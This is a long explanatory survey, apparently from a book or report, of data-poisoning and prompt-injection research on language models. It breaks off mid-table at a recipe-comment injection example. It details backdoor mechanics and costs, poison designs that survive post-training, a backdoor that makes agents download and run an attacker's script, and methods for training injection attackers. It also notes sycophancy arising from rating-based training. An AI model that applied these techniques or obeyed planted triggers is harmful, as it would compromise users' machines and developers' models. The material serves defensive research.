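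Rewriting protects much better against the kind of backdoor tested here than against propaganda, because the backdoor's trigger has to survive too. The researchers also planted harmful answers next to a trigger made of meaningless letters. The harmful content remained in 70 per cent of the rewritten documents but the trigger in only 6.7 per cent, and other triggers did no better. If a developer rewrote everything, an attacker who wanted 250 documents with the trigger intact would have to try about 2.8 million pages, compared with 190,000 without rewriting. An attacker who wanted 250 documents that only promoted a product would have to try fewer than 300,000.

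### Ratings from users

Chatbot companies also collect ratings from the public for post-training. OpenAI says an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's model added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thinks this may have helped make the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. No attacker was involved, but the episode shows that ratings from ordinary users can reach training and affect the model everyone uses.

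A person who rates answers has less control than one who posts a comment, because the model writes the text. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one, and approves the false one whenever it appears. The random choice matters because the attacker can't approve a false answer the model never gives, and approving one it always gives would teach it very little.

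The researchers simulated a log of 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker, and used the log to train Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open-weight model. They tested the model first with questions that offered one true and one false answer, then with open-ended questions.

| What the attacker planted | False or insecure option chosen, before | After | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% | 51–65% | model kept its original answers |
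| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | model kept its original answers |
| Insecure computer code | not given | 53% | 60% insecure |

Guessing between two options would give 50 per cent, so at the lower figure for the invented animal, a model that had nearly always rejected the falsehood now did no better than chance. When the model had to answer in its own words, only 16 per cent of its answers contained the planted material, even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings. The insecure code is more worrying. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it believe something new.

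In the multiple-choice tests, the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time. This suggests that companies may not be able to rely on honest users to outweigh a few hostile ones. But a large chatbot company may collect far more than 10,000 ratings, and the experiment doesn't show whether the attack would still work among that many ratings or get past the company's own checks.

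Some users reward bad behaviour without intending to poison a model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reproduces a real conversation in which a user responds positively to answers that broke the model's safety rules. A developer who trained a model on raw conversations would include this feedback in the training data.

### Paid contributors

Developers also pay people to write example answers and to choose the better of two answers. A dishonest writer could supply a complete poisoned example. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is a rater who can only choose the wrong answer, not write the answers being compared.

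In experiments, a small share of wrong verdicts can damage a model. According to *GREAT* (2025), earlier researchers steered models by poisoning 1 to 5 per cent of this preference data. *SAFER* (2025) cites lower figures of 0.5 per cent for planting a backdoor and 0.3 per cent for manipulating a model by reversing verdicts. The 0.3 per cent result is a poor guide to what one contractor could achieve, because it relied on choosing the most damaging verdicts to reverse. That required calculating their effect on the model or comparing examples across the data, and a contractor normally sees only their own assignments.

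Reports about the industry describe weak controls, not successful attacks. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., describes a Google project run by Scale AI, a large supplier of training data. Futurism says contractors filled the project with gibberish, false information and AI-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024, and many still got paid. Scale AI disputed Inc.'s account. In a statement quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), it said it had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers."

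An attacker might not have to apply for the work under their own name. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, where one advertisement showed an account at Outlier, which Scale AI owns. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, June 2025) reported that Scale AI had left confidential training materials for three AI companies in publicly accessible Google Docs, some of which outsiders could edit without a worker account.

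## How many poisoned documents does it take to plant a backdoor?

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every language model they tested, even though the largest training set was more than forty times the size of the smallest.

This matters a great deal to an attacker who can't see the data. In the earlier one-weight example, the effect of the attacker's number depended on the size of the dataset. If a backdoor takes a fixed number of documents, the attacker doesn't need to know that size.

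### How a trigger becomes a habit

In pretraining, the loss at each position in a text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Training adjusts the weights to make p larger.

Suppose a poisoned document consists of ordinary prose, then a rare string that serves as the trigger, then random tokens. Training on it works as follows:

1. Up to the trigger, the document has the same effect as any other text.
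2. After the trigger, the model expects more prose and gives the random token a tiny probability. The loss is large, and so is the correction to the weights.
3. Nobody can predict random tokens, so the best the model can do is spread its probability across the whole vocabulary. Each poisoned document pushes it toward doing so after the trigger.
4. Clean documents keep rewarding fluent prose everywhere else. The model can satisfy both kinds of document only if its behaviour depends on the trigger.

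The trained model samples each token from the probabilities it computes. When the trigger is in its context, those probabilities are nearly uniform, so the output is gibberish.

A crude model shows why more clean data might not dilute this habit. Imagine a program that keeps a separate tally of what has followed each phrase, and starts with a bias toward ordinary prose worth k observations. After n poisoned documents, it expects gibberish after the trigger with probability

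n / (n + k)

The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula because no clean document contains the trigger. In a neural network, however, all training text changes the same weights, so clean text could overwrite the backdoor, and only experiments can show how much that matters.

Clean data can help the attacker by teaching the model when not to misbehave. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor misbehaved on at most 2 per cent of requests without the trigger. When the poisoned examples did outnumber the clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. The attacker in this study controls the whole training process, but an outsider who poisons pretraining data gets the same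 benefit without having to supply clean data, because the pretraining data already contains far more clean text than the outsider can add.

### The percentage assumption

Earlier researchers measured the amount of poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters and mostly poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data. They tried to make the models produce gibberish, reveal their prompts or obey harmful requests when a trigger appeared. They also tried to make models favour one product or false claim over another without any trigger. Every effect except obedience to harmful requests was still measurable after post-training.

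Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, so a poison rate of 0.1 per cent required the attacker to supply 100 million tokens. At the same rate, a trillion-token training set would require a billion. If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data, larger training sets are harder to attack, because few outsiders could produce and place that much text.

Zhang and colleagues tried lower rates for the gibberish attack, and it still clearly worked when 0.001 per cent of the training data was poisoned, or a million tokens. But they trained every model on the same amount of data, regardless of model size, so a given percentage always meant the same number of poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the percentage or the number mattered.

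### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues separated the two by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size got about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which is an estimate of the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model and dataset size, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

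Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of a real text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data. An attacker could make them without knowing the model's weights or the rest of its training set, but the researchers assumed that all of them would get into the training set.

To detect gibberish, the researchers measured perplexity:

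perplexity = exp(average of −log p over the tokens in a text)

A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. Random text scores higher than fluent text. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was visibly degraded by that point. The increase measures average damage across the passages, not the attack success rate.

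With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so the attacker's contribution to the largest run was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

In the standard run of the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the data, about twenty times their share in the largest run. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data, the attacker would have needed 260 million poisoned tokens in the largest run, or roughly 155,000 such documents.

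The training curves help explain why 100 documents failed. Anthropic's account of the study plots the effect against the number of poisoned documents the model had seen. The perplexity of text after the trigger barely changed at first, then rose steeply, usually after between 100 and 250 documents. In the runs with 500 documents, the rise came about a quarter of the way through training, after roughly 125 of them. A run with 100 documents in total ended before the rise could begin. The reason the threshold lies in this range is unknown. The threshold could also be well below 250, because the researchers tested no totals between 100 and 250.

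Once a model had learned the backdoor, more poisoned documents did little to strengthen it. The larger models ended with perplexity increases of about 400 to 500 after 250 poisoned documents, and the increases were no higher after 500 documents.

Measured in tokens, these results fit the earlier ones. The gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000, while the attack by Souly and colleagues failed with 168,000 and succeeded with 420,000. Zhang and colleagues may have found about the same threshold and expressed it as a percentage.

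However, 250 documents of this length contain far more text than 250 web comments. The planted comments discussed earlier averaged about 37 words, so 250 of them would contain perhaps 12,000 tokens. The estimate that an attacker could plant a backdoor by posting about 6,300 comments assumes that short documents would work as well as these longer ones. Anthropic points out that an attacker who was sure of getting one page into the data could make it longer. The 72 runs did not vary the length of the poisoned documents, so they did not test either idea.

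### Other behaviours need other numbers

Gibberish is easy to learn, so Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers had published copies from many stages of its training, and Souly and colleagues saved computing time by resuming training from those copies. Here the attack success rate was the share of texts containing the trigger in which the model switched language.

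The attack had similar success rates in models trained on the same number of poisoned examples, whether those examples made up 0.1 or 5 per cent of the data. Starting from a later copy of the model, already trained on up to four times as much clean text, made no difference either.

A model trains on a batch of examples at a time and updates its weights once per batch. When the researchers put more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so crowding the examples together wastes some of them. An outsider's documents would normally be scattered thinly through the training data, so fewer would be needed than if they were crowded together.

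The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They measured how often it complied when the trigger appeared, using another model as the judge. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They fitted an equation to the results, in which N is the total number of examples and n the number of poisoned ones:

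attack success rate = 0.86 × N^(−0.86^n)

For a success rate of 80 per cent, this equation gives about 30 poisoned examples when N is 1,000 and about 34 when N is 100,000. This small increase is why the paper's title includes the term "near-constant". The researchers warn that other equations would fit almost as well, so the exact form means little.

When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80 per cent at all three dataset sizes they tried. But the number depended strongly on the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the weights and which an outsider has no way of knowing. With 1,000 examples in total, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

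Pallakonda and colleagues needed far more examples to make a model with 4 billion parameters add a hidden, malicious tool call to its work. They counted the backdoor as installed if it activated on at least 90 per cent of requests with the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when those examples made up almost half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost identical training losses but success rates between 23 and 99.7 per cent.

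In these experiments, the number of poisoned documents needed is therefore constant only for a given behaviour and training method. More clean data hardly changes the number, but a different behaviour can change it a lot, so a blind attacker can't tell from the 250-document result how many documents their own backdoor will need.

### When the poison rate does matter

Poison can also make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this general damage in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They compared each poisoned model with a clean twin on ordinary text:

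damage = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of its clean twin) − 1

The damage was roughly proportional to r^a, where r is the poison rate. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and during training.

This was surprising because standard theory predicts an exponent of 2. A small amount of poison should move the weights by a distance proportional to r. The clean model is already at a minimum of the loss, where the loss is nearly flat, so a move of that size in any direction should raise the loss by an amount proportional to r². Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the loss varies smoothly with the poison rate.

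To get other exponents, they built a simplified model that can be solved exactly. It is a linear regression with many features, in which each training example involves one randomly chosen feature. Most examples are weak, but a few are very strong. The chance that an example's strength exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q makes very strong examples more common. Poisoned examples involve the same features as clean ones but have shifted answers. The learner limits the influence of any single example. A higher limit preserves more of the information in the rare, strong examples but lets each poisoned example do more harm.

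When the learner sets this limit as well as possible, the damage depends on how much data there is per feature:

- with a fixed, limited number of examples per feature, damage is proportional to r^(q/(q+2));
- with a practically unlimited number, it is proportional to r^(2 − 2/q).

For q = 2, the exponents are ½ and 1. Cutting the poison rate to a hundredth then cuts the damage to a tenth when the exponent is ½ and to a hundredth when it is 1. When data is scarce, a single poisoned example can dominate the feature it lands on, and the poison rate determines how many features are affected this way. When data is plentiful, every feature receives some poison, but the clean examples dilute it.

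When data per feature is scarce, the number of poisoned examples matters, because the average number per feature is the attacker's total divided by the number of features, regardless of how much clean data there is. But in both versions of the theory, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less general damage as systems grow. If the features and the data both increase twentyfold while the attacker's contribution stays the same, the poison rate falls to a twentieth. The damage then falls to a little under a quarter in the scarce case with q = 2, and to a twentieth with unlimited data per feature.

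This doesn't contradict the backdoor results. Halder and colleagues state that they did not measure whether a backdoor worked. Their poisoned documents contained a trigger, but their scaling results come from clean text, where a good backdoor should have no effect. In the 72-model experiment, text without the trigger stayed fluent. The simplified model also spreads clean examples evenly over all the features, so the poison always competes with them. Clean documents don't compete with the poison when the trigger is rare, because they never show what should follow it. The theory is useful for predicting how a large amount of bad data lowers a model's quality, but not for predicting how many documents a backdoor needs.

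### Preferences without a trigger

Brand preferences are a test between these two cases. They have no trigger, and clean web pages mention the same companies. In the brand experiment mentioned earlier, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models did so a little more than half the time.

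At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, the preference for the attacker's company rose by about 19 to 21 percentage points in pretrained models of every size. At 0.001 per cent, the increase was 3 points in the smallest model but 11 in the largest.

The number of poisoned tokens can explain this difference. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poison rate, larger models trained on more poisoned tokens. The following comparison uses models that trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens, and gives each shift in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size.

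| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Model size | Poison rate | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |

After pretraining, similar amounts of poison produced similar shifts, although the larger model was trained on about eleven times as much clean text. So even without a trigger, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their percentage of the training data. The evidence is weaker than for backdoors, because it covers only three pairs of companies and the researchers did not design the experiment to separate the two.

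Instruction tuning, which here meant fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety examples, removed much more of the preference from the larger model, as the last column shows. This difference was not visible after pretraining. In the largest model, the effect disappeared after instruction tuning when the planted text looked like ordinary prose, but about 2 points remained when the text had "Q" and "A" labels.

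### What later training removes

The 72 models had been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training.

The German backdoor faded slowly when Pythia's pretraining continued on clean text alone. How quickly it faded depended on how the poison had been arranged, even among models where the backdoor had initially worked almost perfectly.

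Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. The examples didn't need to contain the trigger. But the researchers knew which behaviour to remove, and a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no reason to train against it.

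This may explain why Zhang and colleagues got such different results for different attacks. Their post-training included many examples of refusing harmful requests, and the backdoor meant to produce harmful answers did not survive it. Nothing in it taught the models to stop producing gibberish after a strange string, and that backdoor still worked in up to 100 per cent of responses. The results for planted preferences are harder to explain, because the preferences outlasted post-training in this study's models of up to 7 billion parameters, but Graf and colleagues found them nearly gone at 1.3 billion. The two groups used different data and different post-training, and neither study shows which difference was responsible.

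### Beyond 13 billion parameters

UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concludes that data poisoning could be more feasible than researchers had believed. This is still an extrapolation for the largest current models, because the study's biggest run used 260 billion tokens and developers train commercial models on trillions. If 250 documents were still enough in a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the poison rate would be about 0.000004 per cent, roughly a fortieth of the lowest rate at which the attack worked in the 72 runs.

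The number of poisoned documents needed stayed flat across a twentyfold range of model sizes, and larger models generally learn more from each example, so there is reason to expect the trend to continue. But Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold, or whether it applies to more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety rules.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the one direct test of 250 documents on a more harmful behaviour, a backdoor meant to make an agent run a malicious command. After clean post-training, the backdoor never worked at that dose in models of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters.

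## How can an attacker aim at a model they cannot see?

Attackers who can't see a model can compensate by covering many possibilities at once. They can write text that would suit almost any victim, repeat one message in many forms, or practise on public models that resemble the target. With a backdoor, they can also wait to attack until the model is in use. All of these methods have drawbacks, usually a lower success rate or the need for more text, and researchers have measured some of them.

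### Poisoning a spam filter with a dictionary

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that learns from its users' email. The attacker could send messages but couldn't see the victim's mailbox or choose how the filter labelled them. The filter treated every attack message as spam when it trained.

SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0 (typical of good mail) to 1 (typical of spam). If the training set has equal numbers of good and spam messages, the basic score is

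score = spam messages containing the word / all messages containing the word

Suppose "invoice" appears in 100 good messages and 10 spam messages. Its score is 10/110, or about 0.09. If the attacker sends 100 spam messages containing the word, the score rises to 110/210, or about 0.52. The filter combines the scores of a message's most informative words, so it may now treat a legitimate invoice as spam or mark it "unsure".

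An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can fill the attack emails with every word they can find. Changing one word's score doesn't affect another's, and raising a score never makes a message look less like spam, so a wrong guess only makes the attack email longer. Nelson and colleagues called this a dictionary attack. Their most effective realistic version used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. When these emails made up 1 per cent of 10,000 training messages, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

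In a focused attack, the attacker tries to block one expected email, such as a rival company's bid for a contract, by guessing some of its words and sending spam that contains them. The researchers added 300 such messages to a mailbox of 5,000 and tried to block 20 emails, one at a time. An attacker who guessed 30 per cent of the words changed the filter's classification of 60 per cent of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90 per cent of the time.

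The focused attack used a larger share of the messages, but the dictionary attack used far more text. At 2 per cent of the messages, the Usenet version of the dictionary attack contained 6.4 times as many words as the original training set, so the attacker had written about 86 per cent of the text. The dictionary attack was also easier to catch. In a small trial, Nelson and colleagues measured how much each message harmed the filter's performance on known mail. This test identified every dictionary message without rejecting any ordinary spam, but it couldn't identify the focused messages because they targeted an email that hadn't arrived yet.

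### Planting a command in an agent

An attacker can't write out every situation in which a language model might work, so they need the model to generalise from the poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, tests whether it will. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining data, up to 0.1 per cent of its tokens. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, its tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the rest of its training data, its post-training recipe, its system prompt or its chat template (the markers that separate a user's words from the model's).

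The attacker targets people who use an agent that runs commands on their computer. When the trigger appears, the attacker wants the agent to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that script at any time, so they can decide what the attack does long after the model is trained.

An attacker can plant this behaviour with demonstrations, which are invented conversations where the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Each conversation needs a chat template, and the attacker can't know which one the developer will use. Hu and colleagues therefore spread their demonstrations over 32 public templates and left out the one their finished agents would use.

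A declaration states the rule as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer, and needs no template. The researchers had a language model write these documents on 10,000 topics and in 50 styles, so only the link between trigger and command stayed the same across them.

They also compared two kinds of trigger. The rare-string trigger was a short run of characters that ordinary text doesn't contain. The attacker has to place it later where the agent will read it, perhaps on a web page, and so controls when the backdoor activates. The ordinary-string trigger was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. Such paths could already exist on the company's machines, so a victim's routine request can supply the trigger. The attacker can't control the timing but can target an organisation without access to its computers.

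Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens. They then post-trained the models on only clean data, first with example conversations, then with pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded completing command-line tasks. The table gives the results for declarations at a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, averaged over three training runs. Except in the last column, a test request counts as a success if the model produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

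| Trigger | Model size | After pretraining | After example conversations | After answer pairs | After reinforcement learning | Final model, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
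| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Clean post-training didn't remove the backdoor, and its first stage made the backdoor far more effective. After pretraining, the model hadn't yet learned the format in which the agent receives requests and issues commands. The developer taught it that format in the first stage, which made the planted rule usable.

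The 92.7 per cent figure counts a success if the largest model obeyed the trigger at least once in 32 tries. On a single try, it obeyed about half the time with the ordinary string and less than 2 per cent of the time with the rare one. Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try count because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That measure suits an attacker who doesn't mind which user falls victim. The single-try rates in the last column are a better guide for an attacker who has one chance at one person.

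Repeated tries also help less than the single-try figures suggest. If every request had the same 1.8 per cent chance of success, then 32 tries would succeed at least once on

1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 44 per cent

of requests. The measured figure was 10.5 per cent, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of requests or in the more susceptible training runs.

Part of the gap between the two triggers comes from differences in the test requests. The ordinary-string requests asked for help setting up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. The rare-string requests were for unrelated jobs such as searching for files, and the researchers had excluded downloads and installations. The comparison shows that an ordinary trigger in a fitting situation works much better than a strange one in an unrelated situation, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the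 trigger itself.

The choice between declarations and demonstrations made an even larger difference. In the 4-billion-parameter model, demonstrations ended at 3.2 per cent with the ordinary string and zero with the rare one, even with 32 tries. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a response tied to a certain kind of conversation, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite. A declaration may teach something more like a belief, which the model can apply in formats absent from the poison. The 4-billion-parameter model also generalised to new file paths. After the first stage of post-training, it responded to 92.0 per cent of paths absent from the poison and 92.2 per cent of those it had seen.

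Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, and after post-training they produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of tries without the trigger. Clean models never produced it. The researchers counted any output that contained the command, and another model judged that more than 93 per cent of a sample of commands from the declaration-trained models would have worked.

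But an attacker can't count on getting the average result. Three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string differed only in their random seed, yet their final 32-try success rates ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent.

At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack also needed 100 million tokens of text, or roughly 500,000 documents. At the survival rates that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, an attacker would have to post about 13 million comments to get that many into the training set. With only 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked at least once in 32 tries for 1.4 per cent of requests on the largest model, but it worked on only 0.07 per cent of single tries. That result comes from one training run, and a run with 50,000 documents did slightly worse.

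### Do larger models make the attack easier?

In these results, larger models were easier to backdoor. But Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of poisoned documents worked about equally well at every model size, and Graf and colleagues found that planted preferences faded more after fine-tuning in larger models. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

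| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | gibberish after a rare string | a malicious command after a trigger | preference for a company, with no trigger |
| Poison in larger models | same number of documents, smaller share | same number and same share | same share, larger number |
| Later training | none | full training as an agent | instruction tuning |
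| What they measured | rise in perplexity | whether the command appeared | which of two answers was more probable |
| Effect of model size | almost none | success rose | preference faded |

In the study where preferences faded, the larger models trained on more poisoned text and still kept less of the effect, so the amount of poison can't explain the fading. The agent study counted any success in 32 tries, but that doesn't explain the rise it found, because the single-try figures for the ordinary string rose just as clearly, from 0.7 to 10.9 to 50.9 per cent.

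Post-training is a more likely explanation. Example conversations taught the agents to issue commands, and probably little in them contradicted the planted rule. The other study's instruction tuning taught its models how to answer questions, which could more easily disturb a preference between two answers. If larger models learn more from both the poison and post-training, size could help the attacker with the agents and the developer with the question-answering models.

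The planted behaviour also matters, since Zhang and colleagues found that some effects survived a given post-training process and others didn't. A model has to carry a command, unlike gibberish, over from prose to action, and larger models may do this better. But neither explanation has been tested directly, because none of these studies put a command and a company preference through the same post-training.

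The rise in success with model size is uncertain. Every agent model trained on 100 billion tokens, so the larger models had less training relative to their size, from about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest to 25 for the largest. Hu and colleagues also ran some single experiments in which each model had about 25 tokens per parameter. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the 32-try success rate was 0.6 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8 per cent at 1.7 billion and 0.8 per cent at 4 billion. These results don't show a steady rise, though single runs vary too much to establish a pattern. Until someone repeats the experiment with more runs and much larger models, it would be unwise to assume that the largest commercial models are either the most exposed or the safest.

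### Practising on a different model

An attacker who hides instructions in a web page or email can practise on any model they can use. How much this helps against a model they cannot see depends a great deal on which model they practise on. Practising on public data filters, by contrast, did not significantly help web comments survive filtering.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attempt had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, give the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

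The researchers then reran 2,679 successful injections on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44 to 81 per cent of tries against the other models, depending on the model. Injections that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they succeeded in 25 to 64 per cent of tries against other vulnerable models. Some of the failures were due to chance, because injections often failed even when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally succeeded against.

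Earlier tests showed the same asymmetry. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), an average of 82.5 per cent of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models, compared with 39.1 per cent of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. An attacker who knows only which company made the hidden model could therefore learn something by practising on another of that company's models.

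Some injections also worked in many different situations. One template in the competition, with only small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Like the spammer's dictionary, such a template reduces how much an attacker needs to know about the particular target.

These figures overstate what a blind attacker could achieve. The entrants could read the conversation before their injection, knew which action they had to cause, and got live feedback. They could also adapt a successful text from one model to another, which may have made injections look more transferable than they are. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injection, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

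### What feedback from the target adds

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured transfer and feedback separately. They trained a small language model to write injected prompts, using only the success or failure of each attempt as its reward. They tested its prompts on 560 cases in which an agent worked on shopping, software or everyday tasks.

Feedback is useless if every attempt fails, because the attacker can't tell a near miss from a hopeless idea. Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability s and the attacker makes K attempts at a task. The chance of getting at least one success and one failure to compare is

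1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

The chance that at least one of ten attempts works is about 1 per cent if one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and about 79 per cent if one in seven does. When the researchers trained the attacker model directly against two of OpenAI's recent models, it never succeeded, so it learned nothing. They solved this by training it against a series of progressively harder models, choosing each so that some attempts already worked. Starting with too weak a model hardly helped, which fits the finding that injections seldom transfer from weak models to strong ones.

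The trained attacker also worked on models it had never practised on. Against GPT-6-Luna, it succeeded in 21.4 per cent of cases with one try and 47.3 per cent with ten. Before training, the same attacker model had scored zero. Against the other five unfamiliar models, its ten-try success rate ranged from 21.8 to 95.4 per cent.

The attacker model also did better on familiar tasks. It had trained only on software tasks, and its ten-try success rate against GPT-6-Luna was 80 per cent on those but 15 per cent on shopping tasks. In each case it received the user's task, which someone planting text on a public web page would usually have to guess.

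To measure how much feedback from the target helps, the researchers continued training the attacker model against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, which it had previously attacked without that feedback.

| Target | Practice on the 1.2 version | Success on a single try | Success within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | none | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | yes | 61.9% | 82.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | none | 6.7% | 22.0% |
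| Muse-Spark-1.3 | yes | 45.4% | 73.9% |

Without feedback from the target, the attacker succeeded less than a quarter as often on a single try as it did with feedback. With ten tries, it succeeded a little more than two-fifths as often, so repetition made up for part of the missing feedback. The last two rows cover a newer version that Meta had said was more resistant to prompt injection. Yin and colleagues never trained the attacker model against that version, but most of what it had learned from the old one still worked.

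## How does text hidden in a document take over an AI assistant?

The stranger who comments on the recipe page can also attack a model that finished training long ago. Suppose the stranger uses the comment to tell any AI assistant reading the page to add "buy lemons" to its user's calendar. A user asks an assistant that can fetch web pages and add calendar entries to summarise the recipe. The assistant provides the summary but also adds a reminder to buy lemons, which the user didn't ask for.

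The model only produces text, so it cannot open a web page or a calendar itself. A conventional program around it carries out any tool calls in that text and adds the results to the context, and the model continues from there. Each row in the table below adds to the context without removing anything above it.

| Step | What is added to the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
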